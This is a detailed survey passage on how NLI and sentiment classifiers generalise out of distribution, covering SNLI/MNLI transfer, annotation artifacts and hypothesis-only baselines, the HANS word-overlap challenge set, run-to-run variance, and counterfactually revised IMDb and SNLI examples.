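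SNLI's captions rarely involve time, belief or possibility. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, in which 28% of development pairs contain a modal verb such as "should", compared with fewer than 1% in SNLI. Workers again wrote three hypotheses for each premise, with instructions adapted to the type of text. The 392,702 training pairs come from five genres: fiction, government documents, Slate magazine articles, telephone conversations and travel guides. Test pairs from these genres are called "matched". The "mismatched" test pairs come from five genres that are absent from the training data: the 9/11 Commission's report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press and short articles about language from Verbatim magazine. Individual workers' labels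 agreed with the final label 88.7% of the time in MNLI and 89.0% in SNLI, so the two datasets' labels are about equally reliable.

RTE comes from a series of yearly challenges whose hand-labelled sets had fewer than a thousand examples each. Bowman and colleagues tried to adapt an SNLI-trained LSTM to the third challenge, but the 800 training examples in that challenge were too few for a competitive result. The version in GLUE, a widely used suite of language tasks, combines data from several years of the challenge and has two labels, entailment and not entailment.

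### Converting three labels to two

Testing a model trained on SNLI or MNLI on RTE requires converting three labels into two, usually by merging neutral and contradiction into "not entailment". This changes what a score means. On SNLI, always guessing the most common label scores about 34% with three labels and 66% with two, so an accuracy of 75% is about 41 points above that baseline with three labels but only 9 points above it with two.

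Merging also creates a label shift. One pair in three is an entailment in the merged SNLI data, compared with about half in RTE. The prior odds of entailment are therefore twice as high in RTE as in training, so a model trained on the merged data will tend to answer "not entailment" too often in doubtful cases.

Researchers can instead keep three labels in training and convert the model's predictions to two, but then they must choose a conversion rule. Suppose a model gives a pair a probability of 0.40 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.25 for contradiction. Taking the most probable label gives "entailment", but adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities gives 0.60 for "not entailment". Results are therefore hard to reproduce when a paper doesn't state its rule. Dropping the neutral pairs avoids the imbalance, but it removes the class on which SNLI's workers agreed least, and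 RTE's "not entailment" class still contains neutral pairs.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) avoid the problem in *GLUE-X*, a suite of out-of-distribution tests, by pairing only datasets with the same label types. The 2025 study *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* uses the conversion. Seven OPT and OLMo2 language models learned from only 32 SNLI examples and then took two-label tests, on which chance is 50%. The best model, OPT with 13 billion parameters, scored 82.9 on SNLI, 71.9 on MNLI and 62.7 on RTE. The other six scored between 51 and 55 on RTE. None of the models was trained on RTE, so the scores do not separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of RTE itself.

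### A change of genre within MNLI

MNLI's genres allow a test without any conversion. Hendrycks and colleagues trained four models on telephone transcripts and tested them on three genres.

| Model | Telephone | Letters | Face-to-face |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 77.5 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| BERT Base | 81.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| BERT Large | 84.0 | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| RoBERTa | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.4 |

BERT Base gained 0.9 points on letters and lost 0.6 on face-to-face talk. Neither change is distinguishable from chance, because MNLI's development set has 2,000 pairs per genre, which gives the difference between two scores near 81 a standard error of about 1.2 points.

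These figures are source drops; the target drop is unknown because MNLI has no training pairs for letters or face-to-face conversations. Letters are probably easier than telephone conversations. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, a network that aligns the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis, on all five training genres, which include telephone conversations but not letters. It still scored higher on letters (74.7) than on telephone conversations (72.2). BERT Base's small gain on letters could therefore hide a small loss from the shift.

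Other results from the same paper also suggest that genre matters little. ESIM scored 72.3 on the matched test set and 72.1 on the mismatched one. A simple model based on summed word vectors, trained only on telephone conversations, scored nearly a point higher on face-to-face talk than on telephone conversations. Genre had some effect, since the best single-genre model for each of the five training genres was the one trained on it. But on every MNLI genre, a model trained on any single MNLI genre did better than one trained on a similar-sized sample of SNLI.

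### Transfer between SNLI and MNLI

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) measured this larger gap in both directions in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*. The table gives the accuracies of four of their six models and the drops calculated from them. In each pair of drops, the move from SNLI to MNLI comes first. The BiLSTM is an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions, and ELMo supplies word vectors from a pretrained language model.

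| Model | SNLI → SNLI | SNLI → MNLI | MNLI → MNLI | MNLI → SNLI | Source drops | Target drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 86.1 | 55.7 | 73.1 | 63.8 | 30.4 / 9.3 | 17.4 / 22.3 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 28.8 / 10.4 | 17.6 / 21.6 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.6 | 64.2 | 80.2 | 69.1 | 24.4 / 11.1 | 16.0 / 19.5 |
| BERT Base | 90.4 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 80.4 | 14.9 / 3.6 | 8.5 / 10.0 |

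Training on MNLI transfers much better than training on SNLI by source drop, but worse by target drop. BERT Base trained on MNLI scores 3.6 points lower on SNLI than on MNLI, while the drop in the other direction is 14.9. On SNLI, a BERT trained on MNLI scores 10.0 points lower than one trained on SNLI, while the corresponding loss on MNLI is 8.5. The source drop from MNLI is small because SNLI is an easier test. SNLI's larger training set may explain part of the larger target drop on SNLI.

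Recent models also score higher on SNLI than on MNLI. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa Large scored 93.1 on SNLI and 90.6 on MNLI. GPT-4o-mini, prompted without fine-tuning, scored 87.9 and 82.6.

BERT has a large advantage over the older models in both directions. Liu and colleagues found that, at equal in-distribution accuracy, making BERT bigger barely changed its average robustness in NLI, while pretraining on more text improved it. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025), raising the number of labelled fine-tuning examples from 5,000 to 20,000 improved in-distribution accuracy but left robustness unchanged.

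The pairing is still in use. Kannangara and Dutta train on MNLI and test on SNLI to measure the effect of a "linguistic register shift". *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) uses SNLI as the example of a large shift for a BERT model trained on MNLI's fiction genre. But datasets differ in more than register, and a third dataset suggests that register may not be the most important difference.

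SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) resembles SNLI in subject, since its sentences come from image and video captions, but its makers generated the pairs partly by automatic methods before people judged them. MNLI covers other subjects but was built by nearly the same procedure as SNLI. After training on SNLI, BERT Base scored 75.5 on MNLI and only 56.9 on SICK. SICK's difficulty alone does not explain the low score. An LSTM that Bowman and colleagues trained on SICK's own 4,500 examples scored 71.3 on it, while the same kind of model trained on SNLI's 550,000 scored 46.7, a target drop of 24.6 points.

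The SNLI-trained LSTM labelled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. Bowman and colleagues suspected that small differences in how the task was presented to workers were the cause. A model trained to treat both sentences as describing the same scene will label pairs as contradictions where SICK's judges saw two unrelated events, so part of this loss is probably concept shift. BERT's performance fell more when only the data-collection procedure changed than when only the subject changed.

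### Clues in the hypothesis

The procedure matters partly because it leaves annotation artifacts, shortcuts that come from how writers were instructed or paid. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for them in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It did much better than guessing the most common label, as the first two rows of the table show. Without artifacts it should have done no better, because the premise is needed to tell whether "The man is asleep" is entailed or contradicted.

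| | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Classifier given only the hypothesis | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| DIIN, all pairs | 86.5 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| DIIN, "easy" pairs | 93.4 | 87.6 | 86.8 |
| DIIN, "hard" pairs | 72.7 | 64.1 | 64.4 |

Certain words give the label away:

| Label | Words in SNLI | Words in MNLI | Likely habit of the writer |
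|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, instrument, animal, least | some, something, various | Replace a detail with something more general |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite | because, popular, many | Add a plausible detail or reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | no, never, nothing | Deny the premise or name an incompatible activity |

Some of these habits probably come from the instructions. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, SNLI's workers saw three sample answers: "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The first contains two of the strongest clues to entailment, and the second adds a purpose, as many neutral hypotheses do. Length is another clue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. No single word accounts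 for much of the classifier's success, so it must combine many weak clues. "Nobody", for example, appears in only 0.1% of SNLI's contradictions.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into "easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. DIIN, a strong model of the time that was given both sentences, scored about 21 points lower on SNLI's hard pairs than on its easy ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap gives some support to this conclusion, but hard pairs may also include more ambiguous sentences and labelling mistakes. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard pairs by definition, so DIIN's 72.7% on them also shows that it used the premise considerably.

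### Artifacts that cross genres

On MNLI, DIIN's gap between easy and hard pairs is 23.5 points on the matched genres and 22.4 on the mismatched ones. The clues seem to help about as much in genres with no training data as in familiar ones.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) tested whether artifacts transfer across genres and datasets in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. They trained an LSTM on MNLI hypotheses alone and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a label higher on a random example with that label than on a random example with a different one. Chance is 0.5. The LSTM reached 0.725 on both the matched and mismatched MNLI genres and 0.648 on SNLI, so MNLI's artifacts also transfer to SNLI, but less completely.

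A small drop in performance between MNLI genres cannot show that a model has learned inference, because the same pool of workers produced the examples in every genre by the same procedure, and the genres may contain the same spurious patterns. Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that out-of-distribution examples are unlikely to share such patterns with the training data, so their benchmark would test whether a model depends on artifacts. This reasoning is sound when different people produce the two datasets in different ways.

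Shared artifacts may even raise transfer scores between SNLI and MNLI. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove their influence by giving each training example the weight

w = 1 / P(y | h)

where h is the hypothesis and y the correct label. A contradiction containing "nobody" gets a low weight, because the hypothesis already reveals the answer, while an entailment containing "nobody" gets a high one. In practice they added a small constant to the denominator to limit extreme weights. With a setting that brought the hypothesis-only LSTM close to chance, the accuracy of an MNLI-trained DIIN fell from 68.5 to 61.4 on SNLI. It rose slightly on SICK, from 56.7 to 57.2, and from 41.2 to 48.6 on JOCI, a dataset of automatically generated hypotheses that people rated for plausibility.

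One would expect this pattern if artifacts had helped the model on SNLI and misled it on JOCI. The 7-point fall on SNLI is only a rough estimate of how much they had helped, because weighting training examples unevenly also makes a model learn less from most of them.

### What a model could use and what it does use

A high hypothesis-only score shows that a model could succeed without the premise, but not that a model given the premise ignores it, as Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They selected SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model labelled correctly, then rewrote the premise by hand to change the correct label, keeping the hypothesis the same. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise in which she walks an ox through a green field,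 but follows from one in which the ox carries her across the Sahara.

A RoBERTa Base model trained on ordinary SNLI data labelled 73% of the 300 edited pairs correctly on average. A model that used only the hypothesis would have predicted the same label as before the edit and been wrong on nearly all of them. A bag-of-words model that received both sentences labelled 16% correctly.

RoBERTa's accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain an added detail, such as a motive, and RoBERTa often kept answering "neutral" or chose another wrong label even after the new premise supplied that detail. Overall, accuracy fell from 91% on the original test set to 73% with the new premises. Some of this fall may come from unusual handwritten premises, but the uneven results suggest that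 artifacts in the hypothesis still outweighed the premise in some cases, even though RoBERTa had learned to use both sentences.

A low hypothesis-only score also does not prove that a dataset is clean. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with an artificial dataset. They copied each SNLI hypothesis three times, gave each copy a different label and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this dataset, but any model that receives the premise can copy the answer from it.

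They found a milder version in SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise. Adding the noun corrected 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. One such pair, labeled contradiction, combined the noun "camera" with the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", and similar training captions describe children smiling at cameras. A person could not infer a contradiction from the word "camera", but the association helps predict the label within SNLI.

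Dataset builders still make the inference that Feng and colleagues warn against. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21 to 29 and cites them as evidence that the data are robust against simple artifacts, because random guessing would give 33.3. But if F1 is averaged over three equally common labels, a model that answers "neutral" to everything scores 16.7, and a language model with no premise may well do something close to that. Unless the model has trained on the dataset's hypotheses, it has also had no opportunity to learn the clues in them.

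### Hypotheses written by language models

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of crowdworkers to write test data, which might keep hurried workers' habits out of the data. To check this, Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral) nearly the same instructions as SNLI's workers and had them write hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training premises. A BERT classifier trained and tested on these hypotheses without the premises reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% for SNLI's original hypotheses.

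The language models repeated themselves more than the workers had. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, almost always to contradict a premise, and Mistral did the same with "sitting on a bench". A simple word-counting classifier could exceed 60% accuracy on each model's hypotheses using only ten words, while on SNLI ten words barely improved on guessing the most common label. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300, slightly more than for SNLI, so checking examples one at a time would not have revealed the repetition. They studied unfiltered output, but dataset builders often filter theirs.

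The clues in the human-written hypotheses also appeared in GPT-4's. A BERT classifier that received no premises and was trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's version. Measured as a source drop, this is a 16-point improvement on out-of-distribution data.

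## HANS: sentence pairs built to defeat word-overlap shortcuts

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a test set that checks whether models trained on MNLI judge entailment by the words that the two sentences share. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. Shortcuts of this kind can go unnoticed when they work on both the training data and the test data, but they give the wrong answer on half of HANS. It is still a common out-of-distribution test for MNLI, and GLUE-X uses it as the shifted test for RTE.

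### Three rules that usually work

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models learn three simple rules from MNLI. In the table, each arrow runs from a premise to a hypothesis.

| Rule | A pair where it works | A pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
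| Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" → "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

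The lexical overlap rule includes the other two as special cases, so a model that follows it will label every pair in the table "entailment". Unlike the annotation artifacts in SNLI and MNLI hypotheses, these rules depend on both sentences, so a classifier given only the hypothesis cannot reveal them.

The rules work well on MNLI. Its training set has 2,419 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and 2,158 of them (89%) are entailments. For the subsequence and constituent rules, the figure is about 95%. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 are poor evidence against the rules because the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn to label such pairs contradictions and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

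*Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the shift from MNLI to HANS as a change in the correlation between word overlap and label. Among pairs with complete overlap, 89% are entailment in MNLI and 50% in HANS. The definition of entailment stays the same, so this is close to a covariate shift in which pairs with complete overlap but no entailment become much more common.

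### Thirty templates

HANS contains 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. Each of the three rules gives the right answer on five templates and the wrong answer on five others. McCoy and colleagues chose words so that subjects and objects could be swapped and still make sense. This kept a model from rejecting a hypothesis just because it was absurd, like "The book read the student". Where a template depended on a verb being used in a particular way, they chose only verbs that appear that way at least 50 times in MNLI's training set.

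McCoy and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, "non-entailment", because the difference was often unclear. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests "neutral". But most readers would infer that the actor did not, which suggests "contradiction". To score a model trained on three labels, they took its most probable label and counted "neutral" or "contradiction" as "non-entailment". Adding the probabilities of those two labels instead made little difference, since the models nearly always gave one label more than half of the total. Half the pairs are entailments, so chance accuracy is 50%.

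### BERT's accuracy by rule and by label

The table shows the accuracy of a BERT Base model that scored 84% on MNLI.

| Rule | Correct answer: entailment | Correct answer: non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

BERT was right on 97% of the entailed pairs but only 12% of the others, because it answered "entailment" almost every time. The average of its six scores is about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that always answered "entailment" would also score exactly 50%, so the average doesn't show whether a model consistently applies a false rule or has no rule at all.

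The older models followed the rules even more closely. ESIM got at most 2% of the non-entailed pairs right under any rule. BERT did not always follow them. For example, it correctly labelled about half of the pairs like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran" as non-entailed, but it got none right when the second sentence was the main clause, as in "The professors recommended the doctor".

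People find HANS harder than MNLI, but they make different mistakes than models do. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in another study. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed and non-entailed pairs, at 75% and 77%, so the overlap rules probably did not cause their errors.

### One hundred fine-tunings of the same model

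These BERT scores come from one training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and on average two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples.

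On HANS, the runs' accuracy on the subject-object swap ("The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors") ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Other templates had similar ranges, such as 4% to 76% for pairs like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" → "The doctors saw the manager". But every run did poorly on the non-entailed passives, getting at most 4% right.

The swap scores had a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. The difference between two randomly chosen runs therefore has a standard deviation of √2 × 17, or about 24 points. If a researcher trains one model with a new method and one without it, a 20-point gain on the swap could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error of the comparison to 5 points would take about 23 runs with the method and 23 without it. The problem is hard to detect from MNLI accuracy, which varies by only 1.2 points.

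An out-of-distribution score from a single run measures one set of trained weights and may be weak evidence about the architecture or the training method. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT on MNLI three times. The standard deviation across runs was 0.35 points on SNLI and 9.8 points on HANS's non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, where the mean was 9.5%. Comparing single scores is therefore much safer on SNLI than on parts of HANS.

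The differences between runs reflect real differences between the models. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the lexical-overlap pairs and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Hybrids of two good models, or of two bad ones, performed almost normally on MNLI. Hybrids of a good and a bad model lost a lot of accuracy when the join was in the last quarter of the network. The two groups seem to process sentences in much the same way at first and then diverge.

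### A weak model or a gap in the training data

BERT may fail on HANS because it cannot learn how sentence structure affects entailment, or because training on MNLI does too little to teach it this. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen mainly blamed the data. Earlier research had shown that BERT is good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. BERT therefore probably had the information it needed to handle the subject-object swap, but training on MNLI had not taught it how to use that information.

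Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell the two explanations apart. A researcher takes a model that fails on a challenge set, trains it further on a few examples from that set and then tests it on both the old and new data. There are three main outcomes:

- **The gap closes and the original score holds.** The original training data lacked examples of this kind.
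- **Neither score changes.** The model itself has a weakness.
- **The original score falls.** The two datasets conflict, perhaps because they have different label frequencies or different artifacts.

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" (Liu et al., 2019) fine-tuned two models older than BERT on small numbers of altered MNLI pairs. One alteration added "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which reduces word overlap without changing the label. Fine-tuning ESIM on 100 of these pairs closed more than 90% of the gap between its accuracy on the original and altered test sets. Fine-tuning barely helped with misspelled words.

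On a test of numerical reasoning, training on 100 examples closed ESIM's performance gap but lowered its MNLI score. ESIM is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. The test had its own shortcut, because 35% of its hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral. A fast recovery can therefore mean that a model has learned the challenge set's artifacts. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) addresses the same concern in question answering, using challenge sets as training data.

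Liu and colleagues did not test HANS, but McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen ran a similar, much larger experiment. They added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to MNLI's training set and retrained BERT. The retrained model scored 100% on HANS under every rule and label, and its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% before. This is the nearest available equivalent to training on the target, and it puts the ordinary BERT's target drop at about 45 points.

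This result suggests a gap in the training data, but the new pairs came from the same 30 templates as the test pairs, so BERT could have memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore retrained it several times, leaving out six templates each time and testing on those six. The table gives four of the results.

| Template left out | Correct answer | MNLI only | MNLI and other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
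| "The senators mentioned the artist" → "The artist mentioned the senators" | Non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
| "Probably the artists saw the authors" → "The artists saw the authors" | Non-entailment | 8 | 84 |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" → "The banker ran" | Entailment | 100 | 3 |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors" | Entailment | 100 | 0 |

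The first two rows look like real learning, since BERT solved kinds of sentence that were missing from the added data. In the last two, it failed on pairs it had previously got right. The training data for the last row still included passives with the answer "non-entailment", so BERT may have learned to give that answer to every passive. In the "because" case, it also scored 100% on the matching template with "unless", where "non-entailment" is correct, so it had switched from always answering "entailment" to always answering "non-entailment".

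The extra training also helped on a separate dataset of comparisons, which tests, for example, whether a cat being "not more nasty" than a dog entails the reverse. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. So BERT can learn these distinctions, but it learns them only partly from a large number of template examples.

### Templates and ordinary sentences

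HANS includes sentences that few people would write, such as "The senators paid in the office danced". Complete word overlap is also rare in ordinary NLI data, and only 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs have it. A HANS score therefore does not measure how often the overlap rules would mislead a model in practice.

Other evidence suggests that models also use word overlap on more natural sentences. All 100 BERT models got the same 526 MNLI pairs wrong, some of which have high overlap. In one, the premise says a man left one horse behind and borrowed another, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names.

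Ravuru and Srivastava tested the influence of word overlap more directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite MNLI pairs to remove features such as overlap without changing the relation between the sentences. The rewriting made both BERT and RoBERTa less likely to predict entailment. In an audit of 100 rewritten pairs, 94 kept their original label. The rewriting can also change other properties of a sentence, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the influence of overlap.

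### Later models

Some newer models do much better on HANS, but others still score close to chance. The table includes results for prompted models from *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) and *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026).

| Model | How it was prepared | HANS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | Fine-tuned on MNLI | 52.4 | Ravuru and Srivastava |
| RoBERTa Base | Fine-tuned on MNLI | 74.5 | Ravuru and Srivastava |
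| DeBERTa-v3-xsmall | Distilled on MNLI | 52.3 | Kannangara and Dutta |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Distilled on MNLI | 51.7 | Kannangara and Dutta |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Prompted only | 82.2 | Alavi |
| GPT-4o | Prompted only | 82 | Min and colleagues |

RoBERTa scores 22 points higher than BERT after fine-tuning on the same MNLI data. Better pretraining can apparently make up for much of what MNLI lacks, which again suggests that the Transformer design is not the cause of the failure.

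The prompted Qwen model got 88.9% of the non-entailed pairs right, which implies about 75.5% of the entailed ones. It made more errors on entailed pairs, while BERT made more on non-entailed pairs. Fine-tuning on MNLI may teach a model to rely on word overlap. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a Qwen model fine-tuned with the baseline method on a small part of MNLI got only 45.1% of the non-entailed pairs right. The two Qwen models may differ in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

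A model can score higher on HANS without reasoning better. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o each sentence along with a diagram of its meaning, written out as text. The model's HANS accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI accuracy fell from 91% to 75%. They found that the diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences and made the model answer "non-entailment" more often.

### HANS in current research

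Researchers now use HANS mainly to test methods for removing shortcuts. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), for example, uses it to measure a known "blindspot" in a Llama model. These methods are hard to compare because baseline scores vary. Reported averages for BERT Base after ordinary training on MNLI include 52, 52.4, 55, 57 and 59. Alavi's best result with BERT, from training on twelve kinds of rewritten sentence, was 64.7, compared with 59.0 for ordinary training, a gain of 5.7 points that is smaller than the 7-point spread among the baselines.

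Kannangara and Dutta's paraphrase-based distillation method raised their DeBERTa student's score from 52.3 to 61.5. Paraphrases alone raised it to 61.0, so giving extra weight to consistent examples added only 0.5 points. Paraphrasing may help because it leaves entailed pairs with fewer words in common, which weakens the link between word overlap and entailment.

The amount of training data also affects HANS scores. When Kannangara and Dutta increased it from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, the DeBERTa student's score rose from 52.0 to 68.2 on HANS, but only from 83.3 to 87.4 on MNLI and from 79.7 to 82.7 on SNLI. At MNLI's average rate, 5,000 pairs include about 3 that contradict the lexical overlap rule, and 50,000 include about 33. The extra counterexamples may explain part of the gain, but BERT Base usually scores below 60 on HANS even after training on all 261 counterexamples in MNLI.

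Ravuru and Srivastava obtained the largest improvement for BERT by training it together with a simple model that used only the shortcuts, so that BERT had less to gain from learning them. Its HANS accuracy rose from 52.4 to 65.0, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Its SNLI score went from 80.1 to 80.0, so testing only on SNLI would not have revealed the improvement.

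## IMDb and SNLI examples rewritten to change the answer

Whereas HANS uses templates, another kind of test starts from an ordinary dataset example. An editor changes the example just enough to change its correct label, and researchers check whether the model's answer changes too. They call the edited text a counterfactual revision.

For example, one negative IMDb review says the reviewer had high hopes for a film despite a bad review in the paper, "was extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end". Replacing "tolerant" with "amused" and "sick" with "happy" makes the review positive. Both versions contain the phrase "bad review", so a model that relies on the word "bad" will label both negative and be wrong about the positive one.

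In NLI, an editor can change either sentence. Editing the hypothesis can produce all three labels. The premise "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise" contradicts "The man has no glasses", entails "The man wears glasses" and is neutral toward "The man wears bifocals". Srikanth and Rudinger changed the premise instead, which leaves any clue in the hypothesis intact. For example, "A woman is cutting something with scissors" entails "A woman uses a tool". When the premise becomes "A woman is reading something about scissors", the label changes to contradiction. She could also be using a tool, so this label depends on SNLI's convention that the premise mentions everything important in the scene.

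### Rewrites by crowdworkers

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to rewrite examples from IMDb and SNLI. The final data contain edits by 518 people. For IMDb, the researchers left out the longest fifth of the reviews and sampled 2,500 of the rest. Workers had to reverse the sentiment, keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. They produced acceptable rewrites of 2,440 reviews, of which 1,707 are for training, 245 for development and 488 for testing.

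For SNLI, workers rewrote the premise and the hypothesis separately, once for each of the two other labels, so each original pair has four rewrites. The training set contains 1,666 originals and 6,664 rewrites. Other workers checked the new labels.

The table shows accuracy on the original test reviews, then on their rewrites. The SVM (support vector machine) is a simple classifier that gives each word a fixed weight.

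| Training reviews | SVM | Bidirectional LSTM | BERT Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,707 rewrites | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 rewrites | 87.8 / 76.2 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

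A model that ignored the edits would score far below the SVM's 51.0% on rewrites, which Kaushik and colleagues compare to random guessing. It would give both versions of a review the same label, so it would be right about the rewrite only when it was wrong about the original. With the SVM's 80% accuracy on originals, it would score 20% on rewrites. The SVM must have classified both versions correctly for at least 31% of the reviews, since 80 + 51 − 100 = 31.

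The SVM responded to the edits, but it also gave weight to words such as "horror" and "romantic", which are associated with negative and positive reviews respectively. Editors had no reason to change "horror", so in the rewrites it appears with the opposite label. When a model trains on both versions, "horror" is equally common in positive and negative reviews and no longer helps predict the label.

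BERT trained on the original reviews scores 5.2 points lower on the rewrites than on the originals (the source drop), and 8.6 points lower on the rewrites than BERT trained on rewrites (the target drop). The target drop is larger because BERT trained and tested on rewrites is more accurate than BERT trained and tested on originals. Editors may have relied on a limited stock of phrases. When they made a review positive, the words they inserted most often included "great", "good" and "best".

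BERT does worse on the rewritten SNLI pairs:

| Training pairs | Originals | Rewritten premises | Rewritten hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 6,664 rewrites | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Both | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Even after training on 500,000 ordinary pairs, BERT scores only 54.3% on pairs with rewritten premises. Clues in the hypothesis still point to the old label, which is now wrong. An LSTM trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 69.0% on original pairs and 15.4% on pairs with rewritten premises. Each hypothesis appears with two new premises, one for each of the other labels, so a hypothesis-only model is wrong both times when it predicts the old label and right once when it predicts another. Its expected accuracy is therefore (100 − 69) / 2 = 15.5%.

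On rewritten hypotheses, the same LSTM scored 53.2, compared with 34.6 for always guessing the most common label. The editors evidently left many of the same clues as SNLI's original writers.

### Rewrites by experts

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They call an example's close variants its contrast set. Researchers who knew each dataset well, in most cases its makers, wrote the variants. They did not select edits based on whether a model failed on them, because that would have tied the test to one model's weaknesses. Most rewrites took one to three minutes each.

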